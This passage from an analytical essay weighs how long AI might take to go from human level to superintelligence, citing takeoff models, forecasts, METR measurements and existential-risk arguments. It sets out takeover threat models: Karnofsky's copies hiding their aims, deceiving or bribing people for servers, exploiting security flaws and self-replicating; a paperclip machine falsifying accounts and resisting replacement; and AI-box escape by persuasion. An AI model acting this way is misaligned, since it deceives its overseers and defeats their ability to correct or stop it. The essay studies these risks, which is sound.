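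Generation time also matters for intervals of ordinary length. If each generation takes three months, Chalmers's chain of 49 machines, each 10 percent better than the last, would take more than twelve years to reach a hundredfold gain. If each machine were twice as good as the last, the same gain would take seven generations, or 21 months. An interval of days is possible only if machines can improve themselves without a long training run or a new chip, or if a single generation makes an enormous jump.

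### When research gets harder

In Solomonoff's model, a community of fixed size makes computing cheaper at the same rate forever. Thorstad's figures for the semiconductor industry show that this was too generous. Recent models therefore add a term for ideas that get harder to find. Writing S for the efficiency of AI software and L for the amount of research labour, the usual equation is

dS/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>S<sup>1−β</sup>

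Here δ is a constant, λ is 1 or less and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed, growth slows down. But once AI can do the research, more efficient software means more researchers on the same computers. With a fixed stock of computers C, labour becomes L = CS, and

dS/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>S<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

The ratio λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Progress now accelerates if the ratio is above 1. If it is below 1, progress slows even though machines are doing all the work.

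In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated this ratio from recent history. AI's efficiency at a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, by Ho and Whitfill, and by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought. Another estimate, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, gives only a range, from 1 to 4.

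The last column of the table shows how long, at the central values, software would take to become a thousand times more efficient if the first doubling took six months, the ratio stayed constant and researchers never duplicated one another's work.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Ratio | Range | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 10.3 |
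| Tadepalli | Cost of reaching a fixed score on science questions | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.7 |

The central values look fairly close, but the ranges are enormous. The same gain would take about 1,800 years at the bottom of Tadepalli's range and less than a year and a half at the top. Whether the ratio is just above or just below 1 makes little practical difference to somebody who has to prepare. A ratio of 0.99 gives 5.2 years and a ratio of 1.07 gives 4.1, though only the second leads to an explosion in the mathematical sense.

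In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate the interval starting from the point where AI can do all AI research. They give about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. They also cite an estimate that a millionfold gain could begin with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, and end with 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times faster. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

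Tadepalli's main objection to models of this kind is that they treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model divides research into tasks and distinguishes efficiency, meaning how much work a computer does on tasks AI can already perform, from the share of tasks AI can perform. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the people who do the remaining tasks limit the pace of research, while growth in the share of tasks alone leaves a fixed number of computers with more and more work to do.

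By Tadepalli's central estimates, the share of tasks is growing more than fast enough for an explosion, with a ratio of 3.45, and efficiency is growing only just fast enough. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 percent of cases, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws, so better data on efficiency would help most in determining whether an explosion would follow.

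His model deliberately leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training runs. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that experiments limit any fast takeoff that depends on new physical technology. In his simulations, a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which hypothesis to test but cannot run the test any faster. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test or replace it with a calculation. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker for purely digital work, and a good deal of AI research is digital. This limit would therefore slow a superintelligence's development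 of a new drug more than it would slow the research that produced the superintelligence.

### Bostrom's formula and the three speeds of takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the contest between effort and difficulty as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first, people supply nearly all the effort, but after a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it. If effort then grows in proportion to intelligence, the growth of intelligence depends on recalcitrance. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, linearly if recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, and faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls.

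One reason Bostrom gave for why recalcitrance might be low around the human level was that a machine might suddenly become able to read as well as a person and then quickly absorb centuries of writing. AI developers have already used up most of that advantage, because today's language models learned from much of the internet long before they could do everything that people do. A future human-level machine therefore cannot gain as much from reading it.

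Neither quantity in the formula has a unit, and Bostrom offered no way to measure recalcitrance in advance. The formula is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. For example, two people can agree on how much effort machines of a given capability will supply and still disagree about how hard the next improvement will be. The ratio that Tadepalli and others estimate is a measurable version of the same comparison, but only for efficiency.

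Bostrom also sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff unlikely. By these definitions, Solomonoff's 21 years would be slow, and going from human-level AI to superintelligence in a year would be moderate. People now often call an interval of a year "fast", so two writers who both predict a fast takeoff may mean very different lengths of time.

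### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Yudkowsky was the best-known defender of a fast takeoff. Luuk quotes a premise from Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that after a critical point self-improvement "reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". Yudkowsky compared this point to the critical point in a nuclear reactor. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite layer by layer. Below a certain size, each neutron set free fewer than one more on average, and the reaction died out. Above that size, each neutron set free about 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The team had added layers at a steady pace, but the pile's behaviour changed abruptly.

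The comparison illustrates well how steady progress could lead to sudden change, but it is less helpful for estimating speed. A surplus of 0.0006 is enough for a reactor because generations of neutrons follow one another so quickly. If each new AI system needs a long training run, a generation takes months, and a surplus that small would hardly be noticeable for centuries.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky also looked to human evolution for evidence about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a mind's gains in intelligence help it improve further. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people can do far more, and each step does not seem to have taken evolution longer than the last. He took this as a sign that returns do not diminish sharply around the human level.

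Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered this argument in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so the sudden jump may only show that natural selection began to favour different abilities. He thought engineers would not fail to pursue such large gains, because they work towards useful abilities all along. He expected that someone would build an AI that was mediocre at improving AI before anyone built an excellent one, and that the mediocre one would already speed up research. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This definition concerns the order of events and allows a much shorter interval than Bostrom's "slow".

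The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008, objected mainly to the idea that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. He thought progress comes from many small innovations across the economy, which competing teams copy, buy and sell, so a self-improving machine would be competing with the research of the whole world. He still expected growth to speed up, as it had with farming and again with industry, and thought another such change could make the world economy double within weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed more about whether the gains would be concentrated in one place than about how fast change might be.

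The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between the two in 2011. According to Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, the firm planned to revisit the question in October 2026 with a new panel.

AI's development so far favours Christiano's account. AI systems have been helping with AI research for years, with mediocre results at first and better ones later, and no single machine has crossed a critical point unnoticed. But gradual progress does not guarantee a long interval. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That would leave almost no time for the broad economic acceleration he had expected to come first.

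### What the surveys asked

Most expert surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive, and few ask how long superintelligence would take after that. Müller and Bostrom asked both questions, and 170 people replied. Their median answers were a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 75 percent chance within thirty years. Among respondents chosen from the most cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 percent and 50 percent.

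A straight line between 10 percent at two years and 75 percent at thirty reaches 50 percent at about nineteen years, close to Solomonoff's 21. This estimate is rough, since nobody asked about the years in between. The sample also included many people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence, and their views may have been unusual. The most cited researchers gave more cautious answers, which suggests that including these attendees affected the results.

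Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in their 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after HLMI, and a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would increase explosively over the same two years. The researchers therefore gave a very short interval a low but not negligible probability.

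The headline results of Grace's October 2023 survey, the latest large one, are arrival dates for HLMI and for the full automation of labour. Both milestones are at the human level by most definitions, so the 69 years between them are not an estimate of the interval. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a survey's framing can shift its answers by ten to fifteen years. If so, surveys cannot distinguish an interval of two years from one of ten.

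### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent forecast of a short interval. In its scenario, AI takes over all programming work at a leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. The research behind it estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided by how much AI would be speeding up the work at that point. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed speed-ups. In 2025, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later.

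In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. If everything continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, lasting about eighteen months.

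Forecasts have since shortened again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", one that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without, would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. If both arrived in 2027, at most a year would separate them.

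These forecasts deserve attention because the team publishes its mistakes. In November 2026, the team concluded that AI was speeding up progress by an amount that even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance in August. The new forecast takes that surprise into account, but a model that was so wrong after three months is not a dependable guide to the following year. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

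*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two estimates of the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has long been sceptical of a sudden explosion, still puts it at about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so the two disagree much more about what will happen if there is no explosion in the next two years.

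### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

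A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. If the trend held, the horizon would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027, and 2,700 hours, or more than a working year, in November 2028. Using this trend to predict when AI could do a researcher's whole job requires knowing what length would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows this even for programming, or whether any finite length would be enough. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo had lowered his own requirement from three years to one because a new model impressed him.

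ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the analysis handled uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizon estimates are especially uncertain for the best models because there are few very long tasks to test them on. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

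Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

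A more serious question is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on real work was 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, those gaps equal delays of 18 or 19 months. If real work followed the same trend, the delay would push every date back without changing the interval much. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, in which case the trend on test tasks overstates how fast AI is improving at real work, as well as how much it can already do.

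### How much AI speeds up AI research

Time horizons measure how capable AI systems are, but estimating the interval also requires knowing how much those capabilities speed up research. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

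METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

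METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the current acceleration and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of it. That leaves a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. This is an informed judgement that outsiders cannot properly check because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative.

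A speed-up of 1.7 would shorten a ten-year interval to about six years. To shorten it to days, the speed-up would have to keep growing as the machines improved, which depends on whether each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which weakens it. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was referring to the next year, and an interval could easily last longer than that.

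### Extrapolating past the human level

All these measurements come from a period when people still direct the research and can check most of the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, which provides a clear training signal. Progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests that required judgement. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

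If judgement is the last ability to reach human level, the speed-up at Anthropic could level off as programming becomes a smaller part of the remaining work. The present trend is compatible with this, but also with the machines acquiring judgement at about the time they are already superhuman at everything else, in which case the acceleration could be much greater than the trend suggests.

Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and increased computing power for the rest. If spending on computers stopped rising during the interval, extrapolating a trend that reflected rising spending would overestimate progress unless research by the AI systems made up the difference.

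METR rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, so it cannot rate tasks that no person can do. A model that completed every task on the list would get the same score whether it was slightly better or far better than the people who were timed. Adding longer tasks only postpones the problem, and timing each one takes a person weeks or months.

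## Why the gravest danger was placed after human level

Early writers on existential risk mostly thought human-level machines were less dangerous than superintelligent ones. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists about twenty ways humanity could lose its future, and nearly every entry that involves AI requires a mind far above the human level. If the two kinds of machine were equally dangerous, the length of the interval between them would matter much less.

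### AI in Bostrom's catalogue

Bostrom sorted the risks into four groups. He called a society "posthuman" if technology had made its members far more capable than today's humans, and he counted a permanent failure to reach that stage as an existential disaster.

| Group | What happens | Entries that involve AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster | Badly programmed superintelligence |
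| Crunches | Humanity survives but never becomes posthuman | None |
| Shrieks | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a sliver of what is possible and desirable | An upload that makes itself superhuman; flawed superintelligence; a regime that controls the first superintelligence |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Evolution among uploads and machine intelligences |

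Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. The order roughly reflected how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, but he offered it mainly as a starting point for discussion. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He wrote that a superintelligence could cause human extinction, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so".

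The shrieks also depend on superhuman ability. One upload might improve itself until it was far more intelligent than everybody else, and then stop others from uploading. A small group might impose its values on the world by choosing the goals of the first superintelligence.

Human-level AI has a minor role in two places. In the upload scenario it only sets the timing, since Bostrom supposes that uploads come before human-level AI. In a footnote, he mentions the idea, which he calls common in the mass media, that robots of roughly human ability will exterminate people in a conventional war. He considers this extremely improbable but gives no reason there. Elsewhere he warns that people may overrate dangers that make good stories, and mentions films in which heroes fight off robot warriors. This warning is a reason to distrust the intuition that such a war is likely, but it doesn't show that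 the robots would lose.

Bostrom's whimper scenario is a partial exception. He placed it in a posthuman world, but it works through copying and competition, neither of which requires a machine to be smarter than a person.

### Why the same mistake could become final

Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 contain an argument for placing the danger above the human level, though he did not set it out in steps. It can run as follows:

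1. People are likely to make mistakes in the goals they give to machines.
2. A machine with a mistaken goal has a reason to resist correction.
3. If the machine is only as capable as one person, people can outnumber it, outwit it and correct it.
4. If the machine is far more capable than everyone, it may be able to stop them.
5. The same mistake is therefore recoverable in the first stage and may be final in the second.

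In the 2003 paper, Bostrom first used his paperclip machine to show that a machine could have a completely arbitrary goal, then returned to it to show how a well-meaning team could build such a machine by making a big mistake in its design. The goal is dangerous only because it has no upper limit and leaves out everything else that people care about.

A human-level machine with this goal, put in charge of a paperclip factory, might order far too much wire, falsify the accounts and try to talk its managers out of replacing it. This could be expensive, but somebody would eventually notice the bills. Bostrom's superintelligence could persuade or kill anyone who interfered, and might develop weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power. Nobody would get a second chance to choose its goal, which is why he thought trial and error was useless against existential risks.

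The second step follows from Bostrom's account of why goals are stable. A machine that wants X will see that switching its goal to Y would make it less likely to achieve X, so it has no reason to switch. Bostrom found this reassuring, because a machine that started out friendly would not deliberately make itself unfriendly. But the same reasoning would preserve a bad goal. An ordinary person can follow this reasoning, so a human-level machine with definite long-term goals could already want to resist correction, and superintelligence would give it the ability to succeed.

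In his 2014 book, Bostrom called that ability a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder could be a machine or the people who control one. A machine that could overpower today's world might not be able to overpower one with a dozen equally capable rivals, so Bostrom connected the advantage to the speed of takeoff. If one project went from human level to superintelligence in days, competitors would have no time to catch up, but if the transition took decades, several projects would probably advance together. Hanson's objection that no project would get far ahead of the rest therefore also applies to this route to catastrophe, though people might not stay in charge if several superintelligent machines competed.

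Bostrom still wanted to go beyond the human level. He expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and thought it could protect people from other dangers, especially self-replicating nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then face superintelligence as well. In 2003 he concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to be the way to minimise the overall risk. In recommending this, he gave little weight to what large numbers of human-level machines might do for defence. If they could design adequate protection against nanotechnology, there would be less reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

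### Whether people could contain human-level machines

The third step is the weakest, and some of Bostrom's own evidence counts against it. He suggested that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer with only a text link to the outside might persuade its handlers to release it. He cited preliminary experiments by Yudkowsky, who played the machine himself and talked the other players into letting him out. These were informal games, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so they are weak evidence of how trained staff would behave. But if they show anything about confinement, it is that a mind of human ability can sometimes escape it, since the persuader was human.

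A more serious problem is that many human-level machines could exist at once. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this point in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He accepted that a superintelligence might overpower humanity with superior technology, but argued that enough machines with roughly human abilities could do it too.

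His numbers come from a forecasting framework by Ajeya Cotra. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level machine already has enough computing power for a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that each copy would need 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the same as Moravec's estimate for a brain. Then

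10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 317 million years

The computing power used to train a human-level AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at 5 billion, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. Each copy could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, so their population might soon reach billions.

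Karnofsky chose these rough figures to fit a fairly early arrival, around 2036, and says that the framework's central estimates would give even more copies. The number of copies depends on the ratio of the compute used for training to the compute needed to run each copy. If each copy needed 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, Bostrom's higher figure for the brain, and training took no more compute than before, there would be only about 300,000 copies. But a model that needs more compute to run generally needs more to train, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

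Karnofsky also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the machines want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. He asked whether they could succeed, and left why they would try for later essays. His argument therefore counts against the claim that human-level machines are too weak to be an existential danger, but it does not show how likely disaster is.

### Hardware, human help and coordination

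Karnofsky thinks that people's ability to switch off computers would make things harder for the machines but would not stop them. The machines could behave well while companies installed them throughout the economy, and meanwhile acquire computers safe from shutdown. They might bribe, threaten or deceive people into renting servers for them, or exploit security flaws so that a company's computers appeared to be doing their normal work. Karnofsky compares such machines to a population planning a revolution, which waits to attack until it sees a real chance of winning. He expects some warning signs, but notes that people can go from peace to civil war quickly.

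He also suggests that the machines could house a huge population in a fairly small space, possibly underground. But by his numbers, running 300 million copies for a year takes as much computation as training the model did, and a computer that large would be difficult to hide. A secret site with a thousandth of that computing power could run about 300,000 copies. They could still do a great deal of damage, especially through hacking or weapons research, but they would not rival the human workforce. To do that, the machines would have to keep using computers that people own and can reach.

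The machines would also depend on people to supply data centres with electricity, cooling and replacement chips. If they killed those people, they would have to run the power stations and factories themselves. Karnofsky answers that machines without bodies could operate robots remotely and hire human allies. His answer is more convincing about seizing control than about killing everyone, because machines that seized control could still rely on human labour, as rulers always have.

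Limiting the number of copies might not be enough either. Karnofsky borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If companies ran only a few human-level machines while large amounts of computing power remained for hire, one machine that escaped could make money, rent servers and make more copies of itself. The limit would then depend on the security of every computer that held a copy.

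The argument depends most on the assumption that the machines would coordinate. Some people expect a balance of power to keep us safe, with many companies and governments having AI and none able to defeat the rest. Karnofsky answers that this would not help if the machines sided with one another against people. Copies of one model might well do so, because they would share whatever mistake their developer had made in its goals. Models from rival developers would probably have different mistakes, and a machine pursuing paperclips would gain nothing from the victory of one pursuing theorems. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which some agents denounced a method of cheating that others had adopted. An alliance of all machines against all people is therefore the least plausible part of the scenario. But it may not be necessary, because Karnofsky's 300 million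 copies are all of one model.

Each member of this population is a human-level AI, but all of them together would probably count as a collective superintelligence in the sense of Bostrom's 2014 book. Karnofsky and Bostrom can therefore agree that the machines would have to be far more powerful than any existing human organisation. Karnofsky's argument changes the timing, because if a developer can start the copies as soon as training ends, the dangerous population could exist within days of the first human-level machine, without anyone having designed a better mind.

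### People who misuse AI or use it to rule

Other dangers do not require a machine to act against its owner's wishes. Bostrom's catalogue includes a tyrant, terrorist or "lunatic" who creates a virus that combines long latency with high mortality. He did not connect this entry with AI, but a system with the skills of an expert virologist could help somebody who lacked them. It would not need to match people in other fields, so it could be built before AI reached human level by most definitions. Correcting mistakes in the system's goals would not help, because it would be doing what its user wanted.

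Most misuse of AI would fall well short of an existential disaster. A fraud or an attack on a power grid can do terrible harm and still leave people able to rebuild. Misuse becomes existential only through an unusually destructive weapon, and a person can release one with advice from either a superintelligence or a collection of narrow tools. The two-stage division is therefore little use for predicting when this danger will begin.

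The risk of concentrated power is closer to the boundary between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence alongside takeover by AI.

The repressive regime that Bostrom classed as a "shriek" is a version of the same danger, but a regime might need much less than superintelligence to hold on to power. Bostrom thought humanity could recover from a Nazi-style state that lasted a decade, but that a world government could block progress permanently if surveillance or mind control protected it from revolt. Human-level machines could do much of that surveillance because they could read every message without tiring.

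A ruler also needs officials, taxpayers and soldiers, and can lose power if they refuse to cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence has pushed even autocratic states to take some account of their citizens. Machines that could do the work of officials and soldiers would remove much of this dependence, and they would only have to be competent, obedient and numerous.

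### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about a process in which nobody seizes power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. For example, a café serves people because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century.

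If machines became better and cheaper at nearly all of that work, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not. Students would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the machines even more necessary. A state that taxed the profits of AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so people might have little warning in the early years.

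Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to obtain necessities. Bostrom's "whimper" scenario contains nearly the same distinction. He described "hobbyists" who spend some of their resources on valuable but unproductive things and lose ground to more efficient competitors. If property rights were almost perfectly secure, the hobbyists would only see their share of the total shrink. Otherwise, they might die out. Kulveit and colleagues move this competition from a posthuman world to one where ordinary people are the less efficient competitors.

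This danger requires machines that can replace workers across most of the economy at a competitive price, which is close to Grace's definition of human-level AI. It does not require a machine that is cleverer than its users or has a mistaken goal. People in general could lose their influence even if every machine faithfully did what its owner asked.

The argument gives better reason to expect that people would lose influence than that they would lose it permanently. Early in the process, people would still have votes, property and courts, and could tax the machines or reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure in one system weakens the defences in the others, and that a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. This makes it dangerous to delay such measures, but it does not show that every country would delay them for too long.

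*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But if that progress leads from human-level AI to superintelligence within a year or two, superintelligence will arrive long before most institutions have finished replacing their staff with AI. The gradual process could finish only if the interval were long, or if AI stayed near the human level for a generation.

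### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the emphasis on superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without behaving like a separate species. In a follow-up in their newsletter of the same name, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. A company can add a new capability to its products almost at once, but people and organisations are slow to adopt it and adapt their work to it, even if the technology improves quickly. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. This slow adoption would give companies, regulators and courts many chances to intervene.

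Their conceptual objection is that we should measure power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence, and that much of this power comes from tools, institutions and permissions outside the machine. They consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also think it is not especially hard for people to control AI by auditing it, monitoring it and restricting its access, without first giving it the right goals.

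Karnofsky's argument supports their point about power but not their confidence. The machines he describes have only human-level intelligence and are dangerous because of their numbers and resources. Slow diffusion is also less reassuring about catastrophic risk than about jobs. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users will set the pace, and that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A company could run millions of copies of an AI system for its own research while most hospitals were still deciding whether to buy it.

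The same reply defends the idea of superintelligence by pointing out that similar objections would apply to size. A long, thin snake may be larger or smaller than a person, depending on the measure, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger. This answers the charge of incoherence but does not show whether anyone can build such a machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between the ten best forecasting bots and ten professionals, so the forecasting prediction has narrowly held. But in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers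 at raising donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interests, so this result does not quite refute the persuasion prediction, but it makes human persuasive ability look much less like an upper limit.

The two sides agree more about the first stage than their essays' titles suggest. AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and similar controls are useful while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such AI will appear. They think obstacles outside the machine would keep even a self-improving AI from becoming superintelligent, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is evidence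 against that judgement, although people still direct the research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about policy is harder to dismiss. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For instance, a government that put all advanced AI under the control of a few trusted organisations would make a rogue machine less likely, but it would also give those organisations extraordinary power. How much of that risk is worth taking depends on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might come.

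### Where the danger becomes irreversible

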